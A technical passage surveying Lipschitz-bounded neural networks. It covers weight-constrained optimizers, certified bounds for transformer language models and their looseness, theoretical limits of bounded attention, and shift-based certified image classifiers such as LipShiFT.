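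QK-clip doesn't provide a Lipschitz bound. It uses attention scores from the training data, so other inputs can still produce larger scores. It also doesn't limit the value matrices or the feed-forward blocks. Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz bound, however small its query and key weights are. Kimi K2 shows that limiting attention scores can stabilize training at a very large scale, with much less computation than enforcing a certificate.

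### Training on matrix manifolds

Projecting weights after each step can undo part of the step. If a matrix must keep all its singular values at 1 and a step mainly stretches it, the projection removes most of the change. An alternative is to choose only steps that preserve the constraint. Jeremy Bernstein, one of Muon's developers, described such a method in *Modular Manifolds*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines.

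The method, manifold Muon, keeps each weight matrix on the Stiefel manifold. For matrices with at least as many rows as columns, this is the set for which WᵀW is the identity I, so all singular values are 1. A step A is tangent to this set if AᵀW + WᵀA = 0, in which case

(W + A)ᵀ(W + A) = I + AᵀA

The singular values then rise to at most √(1 + η²), or 1.005 for a step of norm 0.1. Finally, applying the matrix sign function brings them back to 1. Bernstein runs a short optimization inside every training step to find the best tangent step of a given spectral norm.

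In a small test on CIFAR-10, manifold Muon reached higher accuracy than AdamW after three passes through the data, averaged over three random seeds, but each step took longer. Later work made the steps faster. *Muon on the Stiefel Manifold Admits an Exact Closed-Form Update* (2026) replaces the inner optimization with a formula, and *iMuon* (2026) obtains formulas for several manifolds by measuring the step in a different norm. *Infeasible Momentum Orthogonalized Methods for Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold* (2026) instead lets the weights leave the manifold during training, so a certificate would have to use the weights' measured norms.

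Other researchers have looked for looser constraints, because orthogonality fixes every singular value and a bound only needs to limit the largest. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) calls orthogonality overly rigid and instead proposes a projection that controls the size of the weights, although very wide matrices still need spectral normalization. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) constrains only the spectral norm, and tests this on language models with up to 8 billion parameters and on a 200-layer network. To bound a whole transformer, either constraint must be combined with Lipschitz-bounded attention.

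*Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) suggests that the right constraint depends on the layer. In GPT-2 training, the best results came from keeping attention matrices on the Stiefel manifold and giving feed-forward matrices a looser constraint, DGram, which lets singular values grow. Training diverged when the attention matrices used DGram, regardless of the feed-forward constraint. Because the feed-forward norms can grow, the best combination doesn't fix a Lipschitz bound in advance.

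## Language models trained under an enforced bound, 2025–2026

Limiting every weight matrix is not enough to bound a transformer, because attention becomes more sensitive to input changes as the token vectors get larger. Newhouse and colleagues therefore derived a Lipschitz bound for the whole network and trained language models while enforcing the weight constraints. A small model trained on Shakespeare's works performed well with a bound below 2, but a model about 70 times larger, trained on internet text, matched an ordinary model only with a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

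### From weight norms to a bound for the whole model

The calculation first finds a maximum size for the token vectors at each layer, then uses those maximums to bound how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. It measures vector sizes with the max-token RMS norm and weight matrices with the matching spectral norm.

The embeddings have size at most 1. If tokens of size at most s enter a block, its output has size at most

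- ‖W_O‖·‖W_V‖·s for attention, because an average of values is never larger than the largest value;
- ‖W_out‖·‖W_in‖·s / 1.1289 for a feed-forward block with weight matrices W_in and W_out, because GELU never increases the magnitude of a number and the network divides GELU by 1.1289.

If tokens of size at most s enter an averaged residual connection, they leave with size at most (1 − α)·s plus α times the block's output limit, where α is one divided by the number of residual connections.

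For the sensitivity, suppose the network up to some point has bound L and the next block has bound K. After the residual connection, the bound is

L · (1 − α + α·K)

For a feed-forward block, K is ‖W_out‖·‖W_in‖. For attention, K comes from Theorem C.1, which concerns small movements Δq, Δk and Δv of the queries, keys and values. The output then moves by at most

‖Δv‖ + ‖v‖·‖k‖·‖Δq‖ + ‖v‖·‖q‖·‖Δk‖

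The theorem replaces all three coefficients with the largest of them, which gives attention the bound max(1, ‖v‖·max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)) relative to the sum of the three movements. If every weight matrix has norm w, each movement is at most w times the tokens' movement. After the output matrix and the factor of ⅓ that the design applies to attention, the block's bound is

K = w² · max(1, w²·s²)

### A model with four blocks

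In a network that alternates two attention blocks with two feed-forward blocks, α is ¼. If every norm is 1, no token exceeds size 1, every block has a bound of 1, and so does the network. The next table repeats the calculation with every norm at 2.

| Block | Token size on entry | Block's bound K | Network's bound so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1 | 16 | 4.75 |
| Feed-forward | 1.75 | 4 | 8.3 |
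| Attention | 2.86 | 131 | 279 |
| Feed-forward | 5.01 | 4 | 488 |

Doubling the norms raises the bound from 1 to about 490. The two attention blocks have identical weight norms, but the second block's bound is eight times as high because its input tokens may be larger. This effect compounds in deeper networks.

The paper's own formula would give 426 because it divides the feed-forward bound by 1.1289 twice. The scaled GELU already has Lipschitz constant 1, as the appendix states, so the block's bound is the product of the two matrices' norms. The appendix then divides that product by 1.1289 again. This error changes a 12-layer bound by a factor of at most 4.3, which is negligible next to 10²⁶⁴, but correcting it could raise a bound from just under 2 to slightly above 2.

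Other steps make the result larger than necessary. The limit on token sizes leaves out attention's factor of ⅓, and Theorem C.1 uses the largest coefficient for all three movements. Including the ⅓ and keeping the coefficients separate lowers the example's result from 488 to about 109.

The theorem also covers only one head. As with the bound of Large and colleagues, the norm of a full query or value matrix does not limit each head separately, so a bound calculated from full matrices can be too low for a model with several heads. For example, if each of 12 attention blocks had a constant of 2.1 instead of the assumed 1, a bound of 10 would become about 17.

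### Shakespeare

The Shakespeare model with a bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29 and predicted 60% of characters correctly. For comparison, Newhouse and colleagues cite a loss of 1.47 from nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's open-source reproduction of GPT-2. That baseline had six layers instead of three and trained for 5,000 steps instead of 2,000. However, it used AdamW, and they acknowledge that its settings may not have been carefully tuned. The comparison therefore shows only that a model with a small bound can do well on this task, which doesn't establish that the bound improves results.

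Reaching this loss required a norm ceiling of about 2. If every norm had risen to 2, the first attention block alone would have brought the bound to 3.5. The trained norms must therefore have stayed well below the ceiling in much of the network. If they were all equal, they would have to be below about 1.2.

To reach the reported losses, Newhouse and colleagues also had to halve the learning rate with each step back through the residual connections, so that later layers learned faster than earlier ones. They do not know why this was necessary.

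### Internet text

For a harder test, they used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a GPT-2-sized model on internet text to a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time. They started from a record-setting run that trained on 0.7 billion tokens in three minutes on eight H100 GPUs. The resulting model predicted 39.4% of next tokens correctly.

They removed that model's usual stability measures, namely normalization before each block, separate normalization of queries and keys, and a tanh function that limited the final scores. They also replaced the squared ReLU, whose slope grows without limit, with the scaled GELU. Their version had 145 million parameters and 24 averaged residual connections. After every training step, they capped the size of the embeddings at 1 and constrained all other weight matrices.

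The speedrun and Modula models in the table are ordinary transformers with no bound. Modula is the software library of Large and colleagues. The last column gives the largest number in the activations (the vectors inside the network) for a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Model | Norm ceiling | Tokens (billions) | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
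| Speedrun | none | 0.7 | none | 39.4 | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| Modula | none | 0.7 | none | 37.4 | 3.491 | 1,464 |
| LipsFormer | none | 0.7 | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1 | 4.130 | 61 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 0.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 5.047 | 14 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 0.7 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8 | 3.810 | 71 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 0.7 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 | 3.567 | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 0.7 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2 | 3.582 | 103 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 2.8 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 | 3.280 | 160 |

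The model with a bound of 10 is a poor language model. Its loss of 5.047 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the speedrun model. It performs poorly partly because norms of 1 keep attention close to uniform.

The last model in the table matched the speedrun's loss but needed four times as many tokens, which was still less than a third of the 8.9 billion in Karpathy's original run. Since this model had both a higher ceiling and more data, its result doesn't show how much each contributed. A model with a ceiling of 8 might have come close to the same loss with 2.8 billion tokens.

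### LipsFormer on the same text

The 30.1% LipsFormer result comes from a reimplementation by Newhouse and colleagues. They set the smoothing term ε to 10⁻⁶ because the official code sets it to zero, which removes the guarantee. They trained the model with Muon because it reached only 22.7% accuracy with AdamW. Following the original recipe, they also skipped half of the residual blocks at random during training. This is meant to prevent overfitting when a model trains on the same images hundreds of times. It probably did more harm than good here because the model trained on its text only once, so the result is weak evidence about the design.

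The bound of 10¹³⁰ is unreliable too. The calculation used the published LipsFormer theorem but set N, the number of tokens, to the head dimension of 128. Using 1,024 tokens would raise the bound by about 22 orders of magnitude. The more direct argument for scaled cosine attention, which does not depend on sequence length, would instead lower it by about 50 orders of magnitude if the query, key and value matrices have similar norms. None of these bounds would give a useful certificate.

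### What the bounds certify

For a language model, a certificate would guarantee that the most likely next token stays the same when the embeddings change slightly. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the bound limits the root-mean-square change over all their scores. In the worst case, that whole change falls on the two leading scores. The certified radius is then

margin / ( √(2 × 50,000) · L ), or about margin / (316·L)

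If the most probable token is 20 times as probable as the next, the margin is 3. With L = 10²⁶⁴, the certified radius is then about 10⁻²⁶⁶. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the certificate covers no change to an embedding that this arithmetic could represent.

Even a bound of 10 would not protect against replacing a word, because the radius for the same margin would be 0.00095, while two perpendicular embeddings of norm 1 are 1.41 apart. A certificate based on the final weights of the two leading tokens could give a larger radius, because it would not assume the worst case for the whole vocabulary. Newhouse and colleagues did not calculate certified radii for their language models or report certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional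 networks, and judged Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

### Why the bound is so large

Most of the 264 orders of magnitude come from the limits on token size. In a 12-layer network with every norm at 16, those limits grow about 47-fold per layer, even with attention's factor of ⅓ included, and reach 10²⁰ at the end. In the actual model, the largest activation found was 160.

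The next table applies the same calculation to this network under different assumptions about the tokens entering each attention block. The first result is close to the reported 10²⁶⁴.

| Largest token size entering attention | Network's bound |
|---|---|
| As limited by the calculation | 10²⁷⁵ |
| 160 | 10¹⁰⁷ |
| 1 | 10⁵⁴ |

Better limits on token size could therefore remove most of the exponent, but the bound would still be too large for a useful certificate. With token norms of 16, the blocks have large bounds, and these bounds multiply from layer to layer.

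The observed activations make it likely that 10²⁶⁴ is far above the true Lipschitz constant, as Newhouse and colleagues suggest, but they don't show by how much or prove any of the smaller bounds. They come from one batch of ordinary text, while a global bound must also cover embeddings that match no text. A function with small outputs can also be very steep. For example, sin(1000x) stays between −1 and 1, but its slope reaches 1,000.

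Removing normalization can also make the bound larger. Emadi shows that in a transformer with layer normalization before each block, the bound for a layer need not grow with depth if the weights and normalization parameters stay within fixed limits. Each normalization resets the token size but multiplies the bound by about 316 at common settings. Adding it before every block would lower the bound from 10²⁷⁵ to about 10¹¹⁴ for the network with norms of 16, but raise it from 1 to about 10²⁸ with norms of 1. Leaving out normalization therefore helps the bound only when the weights are small, and the models with small weights performed badly.

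### Stable training and low precision

The clearest gain is that the constrained models trained without any of the usual stabilizers. When Newhouse and colleagues removed the constraints from the same architecture, training diverged. Constraining the weights can therefore replace normalization at this scale, although Newhouse and colleagues leave open whether it would in larger models.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) presents a different method with the same goal. It gradually phases out normalization during training and replaces selected normalization layers with fixed linear or affine maps. The pretraining experiments use simple children's stories and models of at most 30 million parameters and eight layers, so they also leave open whether the method works at larger scale.

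Smaller activations could also make it easier to run models with low-precision numbers, which save memory and time. The largest value a standard 16-bit floating-point number can hold is 65,504, and the limit for a common 8-bit format is 448. The speedrun model's largest activation, 148,480, exceeds both limits, while the bounded model's maximum of 160 is within them. Newhouse and colleagues already used 8-bit arithmetic for matrix multiplications in the linear layers but left a fuller test of low-precision training and inference to future work.

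The small activations may be due in large part to the architecture, not just the weight constraints. The LipsFormer model had no norm ceiling, yet its largest activation was only 61. The unconstrained Modula model's largest activation was 1,464, about a hundredth of the speedrun's.

### Overshoot, rounding and tuning

Newhouse and colleagues present their method as fixing the bound before training, but spectral normalization let the norms exceed their ceiling by about 10%. In the 12-layer example with norms of 16, a 10% excess in every matrix raises the bound by about 22 orders of magnitude.

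The reported bounds probably take this into account. The three models with a ceiling of 8 have different bounds, which suggests that Newhouse and colleagues used the norms of the trained matrices. The bound of 10 also fits this explanation. If all norms were exactly 1, the only remaining factor would be the multiplier of 8 on the final scores, so the bound would be at most 8. The excess could come from the overshoot, the scale of the attention scores, or both.

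A norm measured with the usual iterative estimate can still be too low. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above and so never causes a certificate to overstate robustness. They also report that researchers who formally verified a certifier for another type of Lipschitz network found exploitable errors in its reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks could find adversarial examples within that radius.

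Low-precision arithmetic creates a further gap between the proof, which applies to exact arithmetic, and the running program. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers in the common 8-bit format are 0.125 apart, so two almost equal inputs can round to different numbers and the output can jump. A certificate for the program would have to allow for these rounding errors as well.

Newhouse and colleagues found no principled way to set the norm ceiling or the scales of the attention scores and final scores, so they relied on sweeping over values. A developer can choose a bound in advance but cannot yet predict how well a model with that bound will perform.

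### The NanoGPT benchmark and larger runs since 2025

The speedrun record is now far below the three minutes that served as the baseline. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. On 28 October 2026, Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lowered it from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by giving the model retrieved hints based on n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. The 2025 baseline took about 27 times as long, and the constrained model took 5 to 10 minutes. A constrained model that matched the baseline would therefore no longer match the best training method.

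No one appears to have replicated the internet-text results by December 2026. The public release, *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks*, contains the Shakespeare transformer and two image classifiers but not the 145-million-parameter model, so recomputing that model's bound requires retraining it. Retraining is feasible because training is short, and the training logs include the full source code.

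Work on constrained weights has continued at larger scales, mainly to improve training. Franz Cesista, one of Newhouse's co-authors, developed optimizers that take the largest useful step while keeping each matrix's spectral norm within a set limit. *Rethinking Maximal Update Parametrization* (Cesista, 2025) derives them for several kinds of constraint.

The largest relevant experiments are in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, whose optimizer holds the spectral norm of every hidden weight matrix at a fixed value throughout training. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. With this optimizer, the model reached AdamW's final loss in 19% fewer steps, compared with 12% fewer for Muon. It averaged 56.4% on a set of standard language tests, compared with 54.8% for AdamW and 55.3% for Muon. Each step took 11% longer than with Muon. A simpler version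 that only rescales the matrices took 1% longer per step than Muon and scored 56.2%.

Of the norms they tested, the best was about 2 in the root-mean-square measure that Newhouse and colleagues use. So at this scale, tightly limiting the weights did not reduce performance, whereas the 145-million-parameter model reached parity only with a ceiling of 16. This is probably because the larger model kept its normalization layers, which restore the size of the tokens before each block however small the weights are. For the same reason, the result gives little evidence of how much a small Lipschitz bound on the whole network would reduce performance. The researchers report no such bound, and the model's feed-forward blocks multiply two functions of the input, which has no global Lipschitz bound unless the input is limited.

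Work on tighter bounds for whole language models has progressed less. Newhouse and colleagues point to existing methods that analyse several layers jointly instead of multiplying a separate bound for each layer, but they did not apply them. *BlockCert* (2025), which aims to replace parts of a trained transformer with simpler equivalents, needs a Lipschitz bound to show how errors in one block affect the final output. *BlockCert* could not prove that the blocks of real transformers are globally 1-Lipschitz. It certified local bounds for selected feed-forward layers of TinyLlama, a small open language model, and assumed the Lipschitz property for the rest.

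## What bounded attention can and cannot represent

The language model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted only about half as many tokens correctly as the unconstrained speedrun model. Perhaps no function with such a small Lipschitz constant can predict text well. Or perhaps such functions exist, but current training does not find them or layer-by-layer bounds cannot certify them. Theoretical work suggests that a small constant is less restrictive than the experiments make it seem. However, particular attention designs add their own limits, the simplest of which is on how much weight a head can give to a single token.

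### The largest possible attention weight

Suppose that all attention scores lie between −B and B. A token gets the most weight when its own score is B and the other n − 1 scores are −B. Its weight is then

e^(2B) / ( e^(2B) + n − 1 )

| Tokens | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 3.5 | B = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 33% | 78% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 128 | 5.5% | 30% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.7% | 5.1% | 52% | 99.4% |
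| 100,000 | 0.007% | 0.05% | 1.1% | 62% |

One token can get half the attention only if B is at least about half the natural logarithm of n, or 3.5 for 1,024 tokens. Dividing scores by d, as Large and colleagues do, gives B = 1 when queries and keys have root-mean-square size at most 1. One of 1,024 tokens can then get at most 0.7% of the weight. A later layer could amplify that token's small contribution to the nearly uniform average, but restoring its full value means multiplying by about 140, which also multiplies the Lipschitz bound by 140.

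This limit comes from the range of the scores, and not every Lipschitz attention layer has it. Scaled cosine attention with scores from −12 to 12 can focus on one token among thousands. L2 attention has no lower bound on its scores, although its tied weights restrict it in another way.

Even with division by d, a wider range of attention scores need not raise the Lipschitz bound much. Suppose tokens have size at most 1 and every weight matrix has norm 1 except W_Q and W_K, which have norm √B. If the three terms in the attention bound of Newhouse and colleagues keep separate coefficients, an attention block has bound (1 + 2B)/3, which is 1 for B = 1 and 2.7 for B = 3.5. In a 12-layer network with averaged residual connections, raising B from 1 to 3.5 raises the overall bound from 1 to about 2.2, provided the size limits hold in each head separately.

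Near-uniform attention may explain part of the low accuracy at bound 10, but the results don't isolate its effect. The ceiling of 1 applied to all the constrained weight matrices, so it also restricted the values and the feed-forward blocks. The model also had a separate multiplier on its attention scores, so B may have been above 1.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, gave about 4,000 tokens of code to Gemma 2B, an ordinary open language model from Google, and recorded the spread between the highest and lowest scores in each head. The spread ranged from 2.28 to 14.78, with an average of 5.69, so every head exceeded the spread of 2 that B = 1 allows. At the average spread, one token among 4,000 can get at most 7% of the attention, and at the largest it can get 99.8%. Only some heads can therefore focus sharply on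 a text of this length, and setting the same limit for every head would restrict those heads most.

Veličković and colleagues also prove that the spread of the attention scores is at most twice the product of the spectral norms of W_Q and W_K and the lengths of the two longest token vectors. When normalization fixes those lengths, sharp attention therefore needs large query and key weights. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) uses one factor, e raised to the spread and divided by n, to bound both the largest attention weight and how much the softmax output changes when the scores change. A small spread therefore makes attention both diffuse and stable.

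### One token's influence on a long input

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) extended this reasoning to whole transformers. With softmax attention and a fixed number of layers, replacing any token except the last changes the final output by at most a constant divided by the input length n.

The proof starts from the same expression for the largest weight. If scores lie between −B and B, no token gets more than e^(2B)/(n − 1) of the attention. Replacing one token may therefore change its own vector a great deal, but it changes the attention output at other positions, and so their vectors, only by order 1/n at each layer. The printed proof leaves out the change in the attention weights. With bounded scores that change is also of order 1/n, so the result still holds with a larger constant.

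This guarantees robustness, but it also limits performance on tasks where one token decides the answer. In PARITY, the task of telling whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s, flipping any bit reverses the answer. Hahn proves that a transformer's predictions on PARITY approach chance as the strings get longer. For correctly nested brackets of two types, the loss stays above the best possible value by a fixed amount.

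The proven limit is weak at practical lengths. With one head per layer, B = 1 and feed-forward parts of bound 1, the constant in the proof is about 350 for one layer and 10³⁰ for twelve. Hahn notes that some transformer can solve these tasks perfectly up to any given maximum length, as long as the number of layers, the number of heads or the size of the weights can grow with that length. Bounding the weights removes one of those options, so the limit matters more for Lipschitz-constrained models than for ordinary ones.

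Hard attention has no Lipschitz bound, because it puts all its weight on the highest-scoring token and its output jumps when a different token scores highest. Hahn proves that transformers with hard attention can't recognize PARITY or nested brackets either, so smoothness isn't the only obstacle.

### Correct answers with tiny margins

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a two-layer transformer that recognizes PARITY perfectly at every input length n. Its output score always has the right sign, but the score's magnitude, which is the margin available for a robustness certificate, shrinks like 1/n². With their free constant set to 1, the margin is only about 0.0000015 for 1,000 tokens.

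Layer normalization can restore the confidence. If a vector contains only s, −s and zeros, dividing it by its standard deviation gives entries whose size does not depend on s. This restores the confidence fully only when the smoothing constant ε is zero, but then layer normalization has no Lipschitz bound and Hahn's proof does not apply. With ε = 0.00001, normalization multiplies the entries by at most about 316, and the earlier score rises only to about 0.0005.

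Their other remedy is to multiply the attention scores by log n. They tested it on FIRST, the task of telling whether a string begins with a 1. Ordinary transformers trained on strings of length 10 did barely better than guessing on strings of length 1,000, while transformers with scaled scores were perfectly accurate for every training length tested. They also trained English-to-Vietnamese translation models on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Scaling raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 11.4 to 12.4, but made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths.

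Chiang and Cholak could not train a transformer to solve PARITY under any setting they tried, although their construction proves that a solution exists. Near that solution, the loss oscillates rapidly as a single weight changes slightly, so gradient descent has little chance of finding it.

### How fast the scores should grow

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, explain the logarithm with a simplified model. All tokens have length 1, every pair has the same cosine ρ, and the scores are cosines multiplied by γ·log n. If γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 for ρ = ½, attention becomes uniform as n grows, and without residual connections all tokens collapse to one direction in a single layer. Above that threshold, each token attends only to itself. At the threshold, half of each token's attention goes to itself and the rest is split among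 the others.

Other assumptions lead to other rates. If the scores are independent Gaussian random numbers, the critical factor is √(log n). YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, uses a factor of order (log n)². Hayase and Karakida (2026) show in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that the right rate depends on how many competing tokens have scores close to the highest. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, describes a version in which each head learns its own multiple of log n.

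Such scaling is practical under a Lipschitz constraint because the bound grows slowly with n. If B is half of log n, the attention block described earlier has bound (1 + log n)/3, which is 2.6 for 1,024 tokens and 4.9 for a million. Training a language model with a small Lipschitz bound, with and without this scaling, would show how much of its lost accuracy comes from diffuse attention.

### Rescaling a classifier

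Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that a Lipschitz constraint does not reduce a classifier's expressive power, because dividing all its scores by its Lipschitz bound changes no decision. They also prove that for any two-class decision boundary, however intricate, there is a 1-Lipschitz function that reproduces it. One such function is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving a point by r changes its distance to the boundary by at most r, so the function is 1-Lipschitz. If the two classes lie at least some fixed distance apart, a 1-Lipschitz network can separate them without error.

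Researchers have attributed much of the poor accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks to the training loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, rewards large scores. An image correctly classified with a score of 0.5 still has a loss of 0.47, so training continues to push for larger margins on images that are already correct. Multiplying the score by a temperature of 20 inside the loss reduces the loss for that image to 0.00005, so training can concentrate on the errors. A high temperature favours accuracy, while a low one favours large certified radii.

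A small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an adjusted temperature or margin. Another reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, so the constraint did not prevent it from memorizing arbitrary labels. Neither network used attention, but both results are good evidence that a low Lipschitz bound is compatible with high accuracy in image classification.

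The rescaling argument only partly applies to transformers. Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz bound to divide by, so the inputs must be limited first. Rescaling also doesn't enlarge certified radii, so it would not help the language model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴. Béthune and colleagues exclude regression from the argument because the output values matter there. Next-token prediction has a similar requirement, since its loss depends on probabilities and not just on which token scores highest. A fixed multiplier after the network can restore the probabilities, but it counts towards the bound of the complete model. Newhouse and colleagues chose not to shrink their final scores, though they suggest that adjusting the temperature during training could help.

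A simple calculation gives a minimum Lipschitz constant for language. Suppose replacing one word should turn a 20-to-1 preference between two next tokens into a 1-to-20 preference. The gap between their scores must change from 3 to −3. If the two words' embeddings are 1.41 apart, a network with Euclidean Lipschitz bound L can change the gap by at most 2L, so L must be at least 3. For embeddings only 0.1 apart, L must be at least 42. These values are necessary but not sufficient, but they give no reason to think language requires an astronomically large Lipschitz constant.

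### A universal approximation theorem

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, prove an existence result for networks that do contain attention. Their layer updates a query token x using context tokens y_1, …, y_n:

x ← x − η · Σ P_j · A·y_j

Here A is a learned matrix and P_j is the softmax weight of the score x·(A·y_j). Because A produces both the scores and the values, the sum is the gradient of log Σ_j e^(x·(A·y_j)), which is a convex function of x. A sufficiently small gradient step on a smooth convex function never moves two points further apart. So for a fixed context, the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x if the step size η is at most 2/S², where S is the largest possible length of A·y_j. The feed-forward blocks are gradient steps of the same kind.

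The three-token example shows how the step size removes the problem found in 2020. With context tokens 0, 100 and −100, A = 1 and x = 0, the weighted variance is 6,667. The largest allowed η is 0.0002, so the slope of the update is 1 − 0.0002 × 6,667, or about −0.33. The scores have no fixed upper limit, so a head can focus on one token. But no layer can move a token by more than 2/S, which is 0.02 here, so larger movements need more layers.

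Theorem 8 applies to target functions that take a context and a query token from a closed, bounded region and return a single number. The target must be 1-Lipschitz in the query for every context and C-Lipschitz in the context for every query, where C is any positive number and distance between contexts is measured by the 1-Wasserstein distance. For any such target and any error ε between 0 and 1, some network built from these layers obeys the same two Lipschitz limits and stays within ε of the target on every allowed input, whatever the number of tokens.

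The proof first shows that the maximum and minimum of two such networks also belong to this class. It then shows that networks in the class can match any two target values compatible with the Lipschitz limits. Repeatedly taking maxima and minima of these networks approximates the whole function.

The theorem does not contradict Hahn's limit, because its definition of a small context change builds in a similar limit. Replacing one of n context tokens moves the context by only 1/n of the distance between the old and new tokens, so for a fixed C, the effect of one token shrinks like 1/n. Reversing the 20-to-1 preference by changing one word among 1,024 requires a C of at least about 4,300. The theorem allows a C this large, but the network is then 1-Lipschitz only in the query.

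The theorem also does not guarantee a useful certificate. The maps into and out of the network have no norm limits, and Furuya and colleagues obtain the required constants by considering only networks that happen to satisfy them. Multiplying the layers' bounds could still give a far larger number for the same network. The result therefore supports the view that suitable functions exist, but leaves open whether anyone can certify them with little computation.

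The proof also doesn't limit the depth or width needed or guarantee that training will find the network. It covers networks that output a single number, while a language model scores tens of thousands of tokens at once. Extending it to vector outputs is difficult because vectors have no natural maximum or minimum. Furuya and colleagues add that the allowed step size in each attention layer depends on the range of inputs reaching it, which is hard to estimate in practice. They propose looking for other attention layers whose bounds are easier to compute.

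## Certified image classifiers that replace attention, 2025–2026

The image classifiers LipShiFT and LipNeXt remove attention instead of bounding it. They keep other parts of transformer design but pass information between neighbouring patches by shifting, which moves some entries of each patch's vector to the next patch. A shift cannot enlarge a perturbation, so it avoids the difficulty that Kim and colleagues found in dot-product attention.

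### How a shift mixes patches

In a vision transformer, the entries of a patch's vector are called channels. A shift moves some channels one patch left, others right, up or down, and leaves the rest in place. The next weight matrix acts on each patch separately, but each patch's vector now contains some of its neighbours' channels, so the matrix combines information from several patches.

Shifting a channel across patches cannot enlarge a perturbation of the input, because each number moves to at most one place, whereas attention can copy one token into every position. For example, if three patches in a row have the vectors (1, 5), (2, 6) and (3, 7), shifting the first channel one patch to the right, with the last value wrapping round to the start, gives (3, 5), (1, 6) and (2, 7). The six numbers are the same, so the Euclidean norm is unchanged, and a perturbation keeps its size for the same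 reason. If values fall off the edge instead of wrapping round, a perturbation can shrink but not grow.

### LipShiFT

Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LipShiFT*, started from ShiftViT, a 2022 vision transformer that already used shifts in place of attention. They changed most of its other parts to lower the Lipschitz bound:

- CenterNorm, from LipsFormer, replaces a normalization layer that divides by the standard deviation. Their formula omits the factor D/(D − 1), so the layer's bound is simply its largest absolute learned scale.
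- MinMax replaces GELU. It sorts the entries of a vector in pairs, which preserves the vector's length, whereas ReLU and GELU shrink negative entries.
- A linear residual convolution, x + Wx, replaces the feed-forward block. Because the sum is a single linear map, its norm can be estimated directly, which avoids the slack in the addition rule.
- The last layer rescales the weights of every class to the same length.

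The training loss, EMMA, comes from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), which also introduced LiResNet, the first network with useful deterministic certificates on ImageNet. Like the loss of Tsuzuku and colleagues, EMMA raises the scores of the wrong classes, but it raises each by a separate amount. This prevents training from widening the margin over one wrong class while the margin over another shrinks. Menon and colleagues increased the training radius from zero to 36/255 over the first two-thirds of training.

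The table gives percentage accuracies for models with 49 million parameters. The certified radius is 36/255, or about 0.141, the only one they report.

| Data | Clean | Certified | Under AutoAttack | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.8 | 63.2 | 65.0 | 192 |
| CIFAR-10 with generated images | 73.6 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 427 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.3 | 34.1 | 37.0 | 48 |
| CIFAR-100 with generated images | 44.5 | 35.8 | 37.8 | 69 |
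| TinyImageNet | 36.2 | 28.1 | 32.1 | 27 |

CertViT, which keeps a form of attention, certified far fewer images on the same three data sets. The Lipschitz bounds in the table are far above 1, but the margins are large enough to compensate. On CIFAR-10, the model with the higher bound certifies more images. With a bound of 427, an image needs a margin of about 85 at this radius under the general formula.

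However, Menon and colleagues multiply the final bound by 1 − p, where p is the dropout rate, the share of entries randomly set to zero during training. As with DropPath in LipsFormer, this cannot improve a certificate, because dropout is off when the trained model classifies an image. Without the multiplication, a certificate for 36/255 would cover only about 32/255 at p = 0.1 and 14/255 at p = 0.6. In their tests, the highest dropout rate gave the lowest clean accuracy but the highest certified accuracy, and they attribute this to the multiplication.

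Certified accuracy is always lower than accuracy under AutoAttack, so the attack results don't contradict the certificates. On CIFAR-10 the gap is less than 2 points, compared with about 4 for a recent version of LiResNet. Such a narrow gap could mean either that the Lipschitz bound is tight or that it is too low.

Even at face value, these figures put LipShiFT well behind convolutional networks. That version of LiResNet, listed with the same number of parameters and also trained on generated images, certified 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and 50.1% on CIFAR-100.

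### Keeping matrices orthogonal in LipNeXt

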